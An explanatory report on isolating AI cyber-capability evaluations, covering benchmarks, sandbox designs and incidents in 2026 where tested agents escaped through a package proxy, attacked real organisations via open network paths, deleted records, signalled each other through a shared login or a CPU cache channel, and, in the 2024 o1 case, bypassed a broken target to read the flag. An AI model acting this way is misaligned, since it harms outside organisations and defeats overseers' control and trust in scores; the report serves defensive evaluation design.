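# Containing AI Cyber-Capability Evaluations: Isolation Requirements and the Risk to the Test Environment and Its Hosts

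## How a cyber-capability evaluation is built

A cyber-capability evaluation tests how well an AI agent can find and exploit software flaws or carry out an attack on computers. The agent is a language model connected to software that lets it run commands, read the output and choose the next step, often for hours without human direction. Companies that develop large AI models run these tests before a release, and government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and private testing firms run them too. Unlike a chemistry quiz, the evaluation involves telling a capable agent to attack real computers, and the tester must keep the attack inside the part of the infrastructure set aside for it.

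In July 2026, containment failed at OpenAI. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, agents under test bypassed the controls that separated them from the internet and broke into production systems at Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were trying to solve their test questions. Ordinary decisions about how to build a test, most of them made for good reasons, contributed a lot to giving the agents both the skill and the opportunity to do this.

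### Why testers measure offensive skill, and why they switch safeguards off

Developers measure a model's offensive skill because the result determines how carefully they must treat the model. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets capability levels and ties precautions to them. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, was the company's first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document OpenAI published with the model, explains that with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws and develop ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI responded with stricter isolation, encryption of the model's stored copies, monitoring of its full record of work, and an alignment test that such a model must pass before the company's own staff may use it. Developers have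 to measure this skill early, because a model has already been running on their own network by the time it is ready for public release.

Governments want evaluation results as evidence for decision makers. The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* presents AISI's testing for this purpose and makes no policy recommendations. Its headline cyber figure was that success on apprentice-level tasks rose from under 9% in 2023 to around 50% in 2025. Defenders also use the results. After AISI's latest test in December 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to revisit their risk assessments.

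The public rarely uses these models without misuse classifiers, which are separate programs that screen requests and block the dangerous ones. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). When Fable's classifiers block a request, such as one for an exploit, Anthropic serves an answer from the older Opus 4.8 instead. An exploitation test run on the public version of Fable would therefore measure the classifiers and sometimes a different model.

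*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark described below, directly measured how much this matters by running OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with its default filters on and again with them off. With the filters on, the model produced no exploits. The filters stopped 88.2% of runs before the agent had used a single tool, and the remaining runs never got beyond reconnaissance. With the filters off, it solved 120 tasks. The researchers got unfiltered access through vetting schemes that OpenAI and Anthropic run for approved security research. Those schemes remove only the outer filters, so any tendency to refuse that a model learned in training remains, and GPT-5.4 still refused 36 of the tasks on safety grounds.

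A score obtained this way is meant as an upper bound on the danger. It may overstate the actual danger because a real attacker would face the filters and, as AISI acknowledges, would also have to get into a network and outpace its defenders. An upper bound is still useful because a developer cannot assume that the filters will hold. The department's summary acknowledges that every system AISI had tested remained open to some form of bypass.

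Removing a model's safeguards for an evaluation makes containment depend more on the test environment. The models in the Hugging Face incident ran without OpenAI's deployed cyber safeguards, the usual system prompts (standing instructions) or the automatic review of actions that customers' agents get. OpenAI has since said, based on retrospective testing, that its production safeguards at the time would have prevented the incident. If so, switching them off left containment entirely to the test environment's isolation.

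### Task types

Early benchmarks borrowed the capture-the-flag (CTF) format from hacking contests. The agent attacks a deliberately vulnerable system and wins by retrieving a secret string, the flag. Cybench, a set of 40 such challenges, was a standard benchmark for a while. *Anthropic Puts Claude 4.5 on Cyber Defense Frontlines* (Ticong, 2025) reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 76.5% after multiple attempts, double the level of six months before. By April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview was solving every challenge, according to a blog post by harshitrathod (2026) that cites the model's system card. Cybench is now mostly of historical interest because it can't rank models that solve every challenge. CTF-style tasks are still used in harder collections, such as AISI's suite of 95 narrow tasks in four tiers.

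CTF puzzles are also tidier than real software. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) instead uses 1,507 flaws that 188 open-source projects had already found and fixed. In the main version of the task, the agent receives a short description of a flaw, the program's source code from before the fix, and a working copy of the unfixed program for testing. It must produce a proof of concept, meaning an input that triggers the flaw. The evaluator checks this input automatically by running it on the old and repaired versions, both compiled with sanitizers, which are built-in checks that halt a program when it misuses memory. The input passes if it crashes the old version but not the repaired one. Easier versions of the task also provide the location of the crash or the patch itself, while the hardest gives no description and requires the agent to find any flaw it can. A successor, *CyberGym-E2E*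 (2026), has 920 tasks in which the agent must find the flaw, prove it and repair it.

ExploitGym starts roughly where CyberGym stops. The agent is given an input that triggers the flaw and must use it to take control of the program. Of the 898 tasks, 520 involve ordinary programs, 185 involve V8 (the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome), and 193 involve the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system). The agent also gets the source code, build instructions, a description of the flaw, and the compiled program with its launch settings, but by default it does not get the patch. Each target holds a freshly generated flag that no legitimate request can reach, and the agent can obtain it only by running code with privileges it should not have.

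Handing in the flag is not enough, because the exploit must also use the flaw named in the task. A second AI agent reads the record of the run to judge whether it did. This check matters because GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags but used the intended flaw for only 120 of them. On 58 runs that human experts had also labelled, one of the two judge models agreed with the experts every time and the other agreed in 56 cases.

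Lee and Brumley (2026) distrust both AI judges and pass-or-fail scores. Their benchmark, *ExploitBench*, covers 41 flaws in V8 and divides exploitation into 16 measurable capabilities, from reaching the faulty code to running arbitrary code, each checked by a fixed program. They also leave the browser engine's normal defences on, whereas ExploitGym's main results come from targets with those defences off. When Wang and Schiller's team switched standard defences back on and repeated the successful tasks, Mythos Preview's successes fell from 157 to 45.

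These tasks each involve a single program, whereas a cyber range is a simulated network of several machines that an agent must attack in many steps. AISI says that experts build its ranges, and that the hosts, services and vulnerabilities in them form a chain of attacks starting from initial access. One of these ranges, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step intrusion into a corporate network. GPT-5.5 completed the full intrusion in 2 of 10 attempts, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

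AISI's hardest range so far, Zero Energy, has stronger defences and no planted route. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes it as the network of a fictional research company, with separate account systems for its corporate, management and research sides. The agent starts on a machine with a network connection but no login. It wins by recovering the stored, scrambled password of the research side's administrator account, which would give it control of the Windows machines there.

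A misconfigured router in the range let the agents reach protected internal services from the outset, which AISI had not intended. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, quotes AISI's statement that all runs took place with the internet off, so the mistake distorted only the starting position. Still, it shows that a team of specialists can build a network whose connections differ from the design, even when the national cyber agency reviews the range's security architecture.

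### One task from start to score

In a hypothetical task, the evaluator (the body that builds or runs the test) has rebuilt an old version of Pixelmill, an open-source program that converts image files. This version contains a memory flaw that Pixelmill's maintainers fixed two years ago. The agent has two hours to use the flaw to take control of the program.

The model usually runs elsewhere, on its developer's servers, and produces only text. The harness gives the model its tools, runs the commands the model writes, returns the output and records everything. In ExploitGym the harnesses were the commercial coding tools that developers recommend for their models, such as Claude Code and Codex CLI.

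The commands run in the agent's sandbox, a restricted computing environment. For Pixelmill, this is a container, an isolated set of processes that shares the host machine's operating-system kernel. The container holds the source code, the description of the flaw and an image file that crashes the old version of Pixelmill. The agent can rebuild the program, take it apart and crash it repeatedly because this copy doesn't protect anything.

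The copy the agent must exploit runs in a second container, the target, under an account with almost no privileges. The target also holds the flag. The agent may send image files to the target through one network connection and may ask a controller to reset it after a crash. ExploitGym works similarly, but for kernel tasks it puts the target in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own kernel. This keeps the kernel under attack separate from the one the rest of the system runs on.

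Forty minutes in, the agent needs a debugging tool that its sandbox lacks. The sandbox has no direct internet access, so the agent requests the tool through a package proxy, an internal service that fetches software packages for machines without that access. The tool arrives, and the agent continues working. Eventually, an image file causes the target to reveal its flag, which the agent submits.

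The grader then compares the flag with the correct one, and a judge model reads the run's log to check whether the agent got in through Pixelmill's known flaw. Both the grader and the log must be out of the agent's reach, or the score is meaningless. In ExploitBench (Lee and Brumley), the agent can write only to its own workspace, and the grader runs each submission against untouched copies of the program, so changes the agent makes to its own copy don't affect the result.

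Evaluators also store answers to the tasks. For Pixelmill, these are the patch and perhaps a working exploit from the time. CyberGym has a working input and the patch for every task, but ExploitGym lacks a complete exploit for many of its tasks because exploits are so hard to write. Where evaluators keep the answers matters because agents may go looking for them. The agents in the July incident targeted Hugging Face because they inferred that it might host solutions to their tasks.

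The sandbox runs on a host machine, which often belongs to a hosting provider, an outside company whose infrastructure runs the tasks or stores their data. Part of the ExploitGym work ran on rented Google Cloud machines. The models ran on their developers' own servers, and permitted downloads came from public software repositories. This university benchmark was therefore connected to several organisations' systems as part of its normal operation.

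### Why the agent gets tools and packages

The agent needs tools, though providing none would be simpler, because exploitation is largely hands-on work. The agent has to compile the target, watch it run in a debugger, write small programs to test a guess, and start again when the guess is wrong. Without tools it would score badly for reasons that have little to do with its skill, and a real attacker would have them anyway. Wang and Schiller's team list the lack of specialised analysis tools among the limitations of their study, since supplying them might have raised the scores.

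Hundreds of different programs need hundreds of supporting packages. The ExploitGym sandboxes could therefore reach a short list of approved download sites through a proxy that blocked every other destination. OpenAI's research environment used the same idea on a larger scale, with an internal copy of the package repositories running on Artifactory, a commercial product. OpenAI wanted agents to install packages without contacting the public internet directly, and it wanted fewer breakdowns. Some of its other workloads had browsing access by design.

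A package proxy lets an agent get software packages without direct internet access. It accepts requests from the agent and can send its own to the outside world. According to OpenAI's report, previously unknown flaws in Artifactory, the proxy in use, became the agents' main route to the internet in July.

Some tests may not need package access. ExploitBench ships each task with compilers, debuggers and several ready-built versions of the target. Zero Energy's agents worked offline from a machine running Kali Linux, a version of Linux that comes with attack tools installed, and built or repaired their own tools when those fell short. Supplying tools in advance takes more preparation, and if the evaluator omits something the model needs, the model will fail for a reason unrelated to its ability. Still, the hardest range AISI has built could be solved without downloading anything, which weakens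 the case for providing package access by default.

### Where scores stand in late 2026

Anthropic found in April 2026 that no public exploit benchmark was hard enough to measure what Mythos Preview could do. ExploitBench and ExploitGym appeared the following month, and one of them is already close to saturated.

| Test | Earlier result | Recent result | Source of the recent result |
|---|---|---|---|
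| CyberGym | 22.0% (GPT-5, 2025) | 85.6% (GPT-5.5-Cyber, mid-2026) | Machine Heart's *How GPT‑5.5‑Cyber Beats Mythos 5 in CyberGym Benchmarks* |
| ExploitBench | full code execution on 18 of 41 flaws (Mythos Preview, May 2026) | close to the maximum (Mythos 5.2, November 2026) | thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* |
| ExploitGym | 17.5% (Mythos Preview, May 2026) | 54.8% (Gemini 4 Carbon, October 2026) | Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Carbon beats its predecessors* (2026) |
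| Zero Energy | no successes (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 12 of 12 runs (GPT-6.2 Astra, December 2026) | Mathur |

Only ExploitGym still separates the leading models. OpenAI's specialised GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5% and its general-purpose GPT-6 Astra scored 42.4%, both behind Gemini 4 Carbon. The Astra figure comes from Hindustan Times' *Two weeks, a new AI frontier*. Mythos 5.2 solved 341 of 869 tasks, about 39%, according to system-card figures reported by thezvi. Some of the tasks have no solution, so a score of 100% should not be expected.

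The ranking is less reliable than the trend. GPT-5.5 solved 13% of the tasks in the original paper, with a two-hour limit and one attempt per task, but Machine Heart puts its score about a month later at 25.95%. A change in setup can apparently almost double a model's score, and the difference here, 12 to 13 percentage points, is about as large as the current gap between Gemini 4 Carbon and GPT-6 Astra.

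On the ranges, both Astra models solved Zero Energy in every run that went to completion. GPT-6.2 Astra's typical run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the testing firm Irregular, reports perfect scores for the model on Irregular's separate network-attack and exploitation challenges, but no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. This finding and the Zero Energy result can both be right, because Zero Energy was hardened but had no security staff watching, one important Windows protection was off for technical reasons, and the faulty router had given the agents a head start. Irregular also scored GPT-6 Astra at only 52% on evading detection, hardly better than its predecessor.

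The kernel results matter most for anyone running these tests, because a container relies on the kernel it shares with its host. In May 2026 the best model solved 22 of ExploitGym's 193 kernel tasks. By November OpenAI's researchers had used GPT-6 Cyber to develop working exploits for 948 Linux kernel vulnerabilities, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026). In controlled security tests of OpenAI's own systems, agents using that model and others chained flaws to escape from isolated virtual environments and run code on the host machines.

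## What counts as a containment failure

The agents in the Hugging Face incident escaped by breaking software meant to contain them. In other incidents disclosed the same summer, agents attacked real organisations without needing to break out, because they already had internet access. It helps to sort these cases by whether the agent defeated a technical control, and by whether its actions took effect outside the scope, meaning the systems and actions that the test's operators had authorised.

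A technical control is a mechanism that blocks an action whatever the agent decides, such as a firewall, a password check or the barrier between a container and its host machine. An instruction in the prompt isn't one, because an agent can ignore it. The answer to the second question determines whether containment failed, and the answer to the first shows how it failed.

| | Effects stay inside the scope | Effects reach outside the scope |
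|---|---|---|
| **Agent defeats a control** | Successful exploitation, which the test exists to measure | Escape |
| **Agent defeats no control** | Ordinary work, or a badly built task | Open path, or misuse of granted access |

### The four combinations

When the agent in the Pixelmill example exploits the program's flaw to get its flag, it defeats a control inside the scope, as the evaluator intended. Some tests even require the agent to escape its container. In *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (2026), the agent must read a flag on the host, but the host is a virtual machine set aside for the test, so a successful escape stays in scope.

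If the evaluator left the flag by mistake in a file that every account on the target could read, the agent could get it without defeating any security controls. That would invalidate the score, but it would not be a containment failure.

In another run, the agent finds a flaw in the package proxy, takes control of it and uses it to download the patch from Pixelmill's public code repository. This is an escape even though the agent only downloads a patch, because the proxy was never a target and the agent had to compromise it to get outside the test environment.

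In the last combination, a technician forgets to switch on the sandbox's firewall. The agent finds a demonstration website run by Pixelmill's maintainers, mistakes it for the target and crashes it. The agent didn't have to defeat any control to reach the internet, but it harmed people outside the evaluation. It may also have beaten the website's own defences, which would make the damage worse but wouldn't explain how it got out of the sandbox. For actions outside the scope, the first question therefore concerns only the controls meant to keep the agent in.

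By design, the definition does not depend on what the agent believed. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes models that attacked real companies after being told in their prompts that they had no internet access. The prompts set no limits on where to look for the flag, and the models mostly treated whatever they could reach as part of the exercise. If the scope were defined by what an agent sincerely believed it to be, many of those attacks would not count as containment failures. It is also hard to establish afterwards what an agent believed, as Anthropic later found.

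An effect outside the test also doesn't have to be harmful to count as a containment failure. AISI's investigation of its own case found no resulting real-world harm, but Chaos Labs' *When Cyber Agents Go Off-Script* points out that the absence of harm doesn't mean the agents stayed inside the range. They had opened real user accounts and left malicious code on a public platform. A request that the firewall blocks has no effect outside the test, so it is a near miss, though still worth investigating.

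### Four kinds of failure and their remedies

An escape calls for stronger barriers because repairing the broken one is rarely enough. OpenAI blocked the vulnerable parts of Artifactory, its package proxy, on July 5 and 6, after agents had taken control of it. Within days, agents escaped through a different, previously unknown flaw in the same product. OpenAI concluded that security controls must be independent of one another so that a single flaw can't defeat them all.

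An open path may leave nothing to repair, because the barrier was never in place. The remedy is to check what the sandbox can reach before a run starts. Anthropic lists this check among the measures that could have prevented its incidents, all of which took place in environments built by Irregular. Neither company knew about the misconfiguration, and a better firewall product would not have helped, because everyone wrongly believed the test was offline. The earliest known incident dates from January 2026, according to the alignment assessment that Anthropic (2026) published in September, and the company found none of the incidents before late July.

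Misuse of granted access is harder to prevent by inspecting the configuration, because the configuration matches the plan. AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access so they could download tools, and some of them used it to target real people. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) proposes narrower network permissions, monitoring that can block an action during a run, and a rule that someone must justify internet access each time. Clearer instructions should also help. According to OpenAI (2026), whose model took two of the 19 unsanctioned actions, the prompt named the networks the agents were allowed to attack and several systems they were not, but didn't explain how they were allowed to use the open internet. However, instructions only help if the model follows them, and AISI concludes that good containment should not depend on the model behaving well.

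The last kind, interference within the evaluation, is unlike the others in that it is named for where the effect lands. The agent tampers with the grader, reads the stored answers or misuses a service that several runs share. It may or may not defeat a control to do so, so the same case can also count as an escape or an open path. Even if no outsider is affected, the evaluator can no longer trust the score, and the agent may go on to use a shared service to reach the outside. In May 2026, OpenAI's agents used a shared Artifactory login to leave one another messages, without exploiting any flaw. By July 4 their activity had overloaded the service and taken it down. The remedy is to give each run its own login and to keep graders and answers on machines that the agent can't reach. OpenAI removed the shared login from new research workloads only after the outage.

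The OpenAI case involved several of these failures in sequence, so using a single label for the whole incident hides some of the repairs needed. Siddik (2026) makes a related point about the breakout itself in *Cyber-Capable AI Agents*. The breakout can be described as an agent overstepping the limits of its objective or as a technical escalation, but both descriptions refer to the same event, which should be counted only once.

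### The o1 case of 2024

An older and much milder incident is harder to classify under the definitions. In September 2024, OpenAI (2024) published the system card for o1, its first family of models trained to reason at length before answering. It reports that a version of o1-preview without the final safety training attempted a CTF task whose target was a program in a separate container. A bug in the evaluation infrastructure kept the container from starting, so the model had nothing to attack.

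The model scanned the task's network to check for a fault. It didn't find the target, but it found the management interface of Docker, the software that started and stopped the containers. A misconfiguration had given the model access to this interface on the evaluation's host virtual machine. The model listed the containers, identified the broken one and briefly tried to diagnose it. When it couldn't repair the container, it started a new copy with a start command altered to print the flag, then read the flag in the logs.

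On the first question, the model does not seem to have defeated any control, since the system card describes an interface that was already accessible. On the second, its actions took effect outside the scope. The task was to exploit a program in the target container, but the model instead sent commands to the system that ran the test. By the definitions used here, the model interfered within the evaluation through an open path, which counts as a containment failure but not an escape.

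OpenAI would probably find the term "containment failure" too strong. According to the system card, the company's security didn't rely on the barrier between container and host or on the virtual machine's boundary, and the infrastructure "remained secure as it was designed to". The outer boundary therefore held, and the failure was confined to the test. But OpenAI could say this only because it had planned for the inner boundaries to fail. If an evaluator had relied on them, the agent would have controlled the evaluator's containers.

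Security specialists often use "escape" more broadly, to mean that an attacker gains control of something beyond the container, even through an interface left open by mistake. For example, one of the easiest of the 18 scenarios in the container-escape benchmark mentioned above involves access to Docker's own control socket. The o1 run comes close to an escape in this sense. The narrower meaning is more useful for deciding what to fix, because OpenAI needed to close an interface in this case rather than strengthen a broken barrier.

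It was also a clever solution. CTF contests have always rewarded unexpected routes, and according to a footnote in the same system card, most of the solutions the models found were shortcuts the contest organisers hadn't foreseen. OpenAI counted those as successes. One shortcut used a simpler technique than a programming puzzle's designers intended, but it still solved the puzzle. In the Docker case the model bypassed the target entirely, so its flag was no evidence that it could exploit the program. Because the target was down, there was no legitimate route to the flag, and the most useful response would have been to report the fault.

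OpenAI called the behaviour "benign" and typical of the troubleshooting it expects from models. But it also saw elements of power seeking, because the model had gathered more resources when its goal proved impossible and then used them to reach the goal in an unexpected way. ZME Science wrote in its headline that the model had "escaped containment".

### The dispute over the word "escape"

The same disagreement returned in 2026, this time over incidents with real victims. Anthropic wrote that its models had reached the internet "via an open path" and had never deliberately tried to escape, whereas OpenAI's models had exploited an unknown flaw to get out. AISI said its own case was not a sandbox escape because it had intentionally allowed internet access. OpenAI similarly said that a separate incident at Irregular, in which an OpenAI model broke into a real website, involved no "sophisticated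 sandbox escape".

Many headlines described Anthropic's incidents as escapes. ABC News' *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations* (2026) also reported Anthropic as saying that its models had "broken out" of an isolated environment, but Anthropic's post uses that phrase only about OpenAI's models. Muncaster (2026) also used "escaped" in *Anthropic Reveals Claude Escaped Testing, Breaching Three Companies*, and Constantin (2026), in *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal*, applied the word to AISI's case as well. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) avoided the word in its headline and reported that a misunderstanding had left the environment connected. SecureWorld's *Second Lab, Same Failure* equates the failure with OpenAI's in its title, but its text explains that the two were different.

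The headlines about an escape are easier to defend for Anthropic's case than for AISI's. Anthropic's models were supposed to be sealed in, so leaving was an escape in the ordinary sense, even if the way out was open. AISI's agents were allowed out, and the problem was what they did there. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, classifies the AISI case as "genie behavior", which describes the agent's conduct regardless of which boundary it crossed.

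The word is contentious partly because it suggests who was at fault. "Escape" suggests a model that wanted to get out, while "misconfiguration" suggests an ordinary staff error. In July, Anthropic judged its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, though it conceded that the line wasn't perfectly sharp. Six weeks later it revised that assessment. The open path was still a misconfiguration, but Anthropic now found that the models had shown biased reasoning and recklessness, and said it should not have made such strong claims about their beliefs based on what they said. Its new tests examine the two questions separately. In one, the only solution is outside the stated scope, while others can't be completed without probing or breaking the sandbox boundary. A model can therefore behave badly even if its developer is right that it didn't escape.

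The distinction does matter for deciding what to repair and for judging a model's skill from an incident. Breaking out through a zero-day takes a very capable agent, whereas Anthropic's models got into real companies with basic techniques such as exploiting weak passwords. Weaker models could do the same if someone left a path open. The distinction also matters to other users of the broken software. A forgotten firewall rule usually endangers nobody else's installation, but OpenAI had to report the Artifactory flaw it found in early July to the product's maker because the same flaw could exist in other customers' installations.

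Whether an incident counts as a containment failure makes little difference to the organisations that the agents attacked. In the most serious of the three cases Anthropic disclosed in July, the model downloaded a real company's user data in bulk and deleted records. The company had the same damage to deal with whether the model had broken a barrier or found none. The two organisations Anthropic had reached by the end of July hadn't noticed the intrusions. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler considers the OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI cases materially different in their facts and risks, but thinks they raise the same legal questions: who had authority for the agent's actions, who is accountable for them, and what evidence can show what happened.

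## Separating the agent's code from its host machine

The agent's container in the Pixelmill example shares its host machine's Linux kernel. Programs inside and outside the container must make system calls to this kernel to open files, get more memory or send network traffic. An agent that finds a flaw in how the kernel handles one of these calls may gain control of the host machine. Evaluators can add more separation between the agent and the host, though this makes the evaluation somewhat slower or less convenient to run.

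### Four kinds of sandbox

| Kind | Shared with the host machine | What an attacker needs | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Container | The whole kernel and the hardware | A careless setting, or a flaw in the kernel or in the software that starts containers | Very little |
| Container with an intercepting kernel layer, such as gVisor | The kernel, through a much shorter list of calls, and the hardware | A flaw in the intercepting layer, then usually another in the host's kernel | Slower system calls, and some programs don't run |
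| MicroVM, such as Firecracker | The hardware, the host kernel's virtualisation code and a few simulated devices | A flaw in that code or in a device, usually after taking over the microVM's own kernel | More memory, a second kernel to maintain, few devices |
| Full virtual machine, such as one run by QEMU | As for a microVM, with many more simulated devices | As for a microVM, with more devices to attack | Slowest start and most memory, but the most convenient to work in |

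A container is a set of restrictions on processes. The kernel gives these processes their own files, process list and network settings, and withholds most administrator privileges. Someone has to configure these restrictions, and one overly permissive setting can undo them. Plain Docker containers are still the usual choice in open-source agent software and developers' own tools, because they are fast and compatible with most programs. The largest commercial providers typically use microVMs or gVisor, according to *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape*.

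gVisor is an ordinary program that imitates a kernel. It handles most of the container's system calls itself and passes only a limited set of requests to the real kernel. It has had flaws of its own, and Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues (2026), in *Airlock*, cite published vulnerabilities in its networking code. It also suits some cyber evaluations badly, since a task about a flaw in the Linux kernel won't work on an imitation that lacks the flaw.

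An agent that compromises a virtual machine's kernel controls only the simulated computer. But that computer needs a disk and a network card, which software on the host usually simulates, exchanging data with the virtual machine through shared memory. The agent can attack any of this software by sending it malformed data. A full virtual machine may also simulate a screen and much other hardware, which is convenient for its operators but gives the agent more to attack.

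Even microVMs share a processor if they run on the same computer. The Tom's Hardware article *OpenAI's isolated red-team AI agents built a hidden CPU cache channel* describes a test in which agents in separate microVMs were asked to exchange data and did so through the processor's cache, without having to leave their microVMs.

One stricter design, Airlock, pairs the agent's virtual machine with a second one that handles every file and network request, and uses processor features to shield both from the host. On a small development board, Airlock reduced file-system performance and increased the delay for short messages by less than 15% each, but it cut network bandwidth by half or more. Abdollahi and colleagues think this would barely affect typical agent tasks. Their prototype is built for Arm processors, and they have not yet adapted it to AMD's and Intel's.

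### SandboxEscapeBench

SandboxEscapeBench, the container-escape benchmark mentioned earlier, was built mostly by AISI staff. It runs the agent's container inside a virtual machine, which serves as the container's host and holds the flag. The agent is told that it is in a container and where the flag is, but not which weakness to use. It usually has administrator rights within the container.

Each of the 18 tasks contains a deliberate weakness of a publicly documented type. Four involve orchestration, the software that manages groups of containers, and use weaknesses such as excessive permissions and exposed secrets. Eight involve the runtime, which starts and runs individual containers, and use weaknesses such as overprivileged containers, exposed management interfaces and known runtime flaws. The other six involve the kernel, and most are based on old flaws. A security expert rated each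 task from 1 (under ten minutes for a specialist) to 5 (about two hours), and two other experts largely agreed.

The original study covered nine models: GPT-5, its mini and nano versions, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, and the open-weight GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-R1. Each had five attempts per task and a limit of 2.5 million tokens, the word fragments a model reads and writes. The large models did well on levels 1 and 2, which mostly involve misconfigurations. GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 each succeeded in 40% of attempts at level 3, and no model solved any task at level 4 or 5.

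Across all tasks, GPT-5 escaped in 50% of runs and Opus 4.5 in 49%, compared with 18% for Haiku 4.5 and 16% for GPT-OSS-120B. GPT-5.2, the successor to GPT-5, escaped in only 27%. The paper suggests that changes in training may have weakened its skills as an agent. But GPT-5.2 also stopped before its budget ran out in 92% of its failed runs and often asked for proof of authorisation, so its score may reflect its willingness as much as its ability.

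Escapes were also cheap, with many runs costing about a dollar. Each tenfold increase in the token budget raised the success rate by roughly the same amount. Naming the weakness in advance roughly doubled Opus 4.5's success rate on hard tasks, but made little difference to GPT-5 unless its budget was very small.

### Results on newer models

Within two months of publication, the benchmark was nearly useless for ranking the best models. The researchers added results for Claude Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.5. Mythos Preview solved every task at least once in five attempts. Opus 4.5, released less than five months before Mythos Preview was announced, had reached 56%. Some of the gain may come from the newer models' budget of 100 million tokens, forty times the original limit.

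Mythos Preview still failed in 14 of its 90 runs. In all 14, the sandbox stopped responding after the agent attacked it, and the same happened in about half to two-thirds of the other three models' failures. Across the newer models, 18 of these crashes also took down the virtual machine, typically after the agent attacked the kernel. The benchmark reasonably counts a crash as a failure, because a real attacker who crashed the system would lose access and attract attention. But a crash can also be a problem for the evaluator if other work is running on the same machine.

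The paper warns against reading these scores as the odds of a break-in at a defended company. The researchers planted the weaknesses, nobody was watching for intruders, and the agents did not need to be stealthy. But the agents were also fairly simple, so better-equipped ones might do more. The study did not cover breaking out of the virtual machine itself.

Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026) describes a test that a researcher at the security firm ran in August 2026 with preview access to GPT-5.6-Cyber. The agent had to break out of a QEMU virtual machine on the researcher's own Linux computer and read a flag on that computer. It first built an exploit for a recently disclosed flaw in the host's kernel. The exploit locked up the computer, which the researcher counted as an escape, though the agent never got the flag that way.

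The researcher then installed every update that Debian 12, the Linux distribution, offered. The agent still escaped, by combining two flaws in a networking library. The library's developers had already fixed both flaws, but Debian's package didn't yet include the fixes, and nobody had labelled one of the flaws as a security problem. After the researcher rebuilt QEMU and the library from their latest source code, the agent worked for about 12 hours and escaped again, using three zero-days and a kernel flaw whose fix hadn't reached Debian.

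The test used one computer, which ran an old release of Linux with some processor protections switched off. The agent also started outside the virtual machine, with a login to it, and the researcher relied on checking the finished exploit for cheating. Still, the last escape depended on more than neglected updates. The same agent failed to escape from Firecracker, although it locked up the host again through kernel flaws that developers had already fixed. Trail of Bits thinks the agent might have escaped with more time.

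OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published in October, reports escapes from hardened virtual machines as well. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados*, OpenAI gave the agents code and configuration details for isolated copies of its infrastructure, an advantage that an outsider would lack.

### Why a test of escape needs a second boundary

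Without the outer virtual machine, every success at a SandboxEscapeBench task would be a real breach of AISI's host machine, and the agent could then read or change whatever else was on it. AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* gives this as the reason for the nested design.

This reasoning also applies to evaluations that don't test escape. An agent that must exploit Pixelmill has no instruction to attack its sandbox, but both tasks require much the same skills, and the sandbox's software also has flaws. The evaluator can't assume that the agent is too weak to break out, because the purpose of the test is to find out how strong it is. Evaluators should therefore design any exploit-finding evaluation as though the innermost boundary will fail.

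The second boundary should also differ in kind from the first. Nesting one container inside another adds little if both depend on the same kernel, since one kernel flaw can defeat both. To reach the host, an agent in a container inside a virtual machine needs a way out of the container and then a separate flaw in the virtual machine's software or devices.

The space between the two boundaries shouldn't contain anything that helps the agent further, such as login details or the answers to other tasks. This is easy to get wrong. While AISI's team was developing SandboxEscapeBench, models found four unintended routes to the flag. Two used default login details that the team had left active on the virtual machine, and two used a kernel flaw that was easier to exploit than the planted one.

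Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* divides the risk of giving an agent access into the likelihood of a failure and the damage it could do. A second boundary mainly reduces the damage. Tom's Hardware reports that in some of OpenAI's October tests, the agent started with full control of its host machine, to test whether it could still reach the internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes restricted sandboxes, virtual machines around them, and a network perimeter around the whole cluster.

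Nesting a container inside a virtual machine protects only the host machine, so the network needs its own boundary. SandboxEscapeBench's containers had access to the public internet, and a virtual machine that forwards this traffic does not limit what the agent can reach there.

### Is a container enough?

When an agent runs in a container, only the host's kernel, the container software and their settings separate it from the host machine. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre advises that this separation is generally not a strong boundary by itself. It recommends a virtual machine as the bare minimum, with further container restrictions inside it.

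The next premise is that the agents under test can exploit kernel flaws, which is hard to deny for the leading models now. Mythos Preview solved all six of SandboxEscapeBench's kernel tasks at least once, and OpenAI's researchers had developed hundreds of kernel exploits with GPT-6 Cyber by November.

The argument also depends on the host machine having a flaw that the agent can find and reach from inside the container, which is less certain. Trail of Bits' experiment shows that an updated system can still contain published flaws, because fixes take time to reach users, and that an agent can find new flaws. But a well-configured container blocks many of the system calls that an exploit might need, and the agent has limited time.

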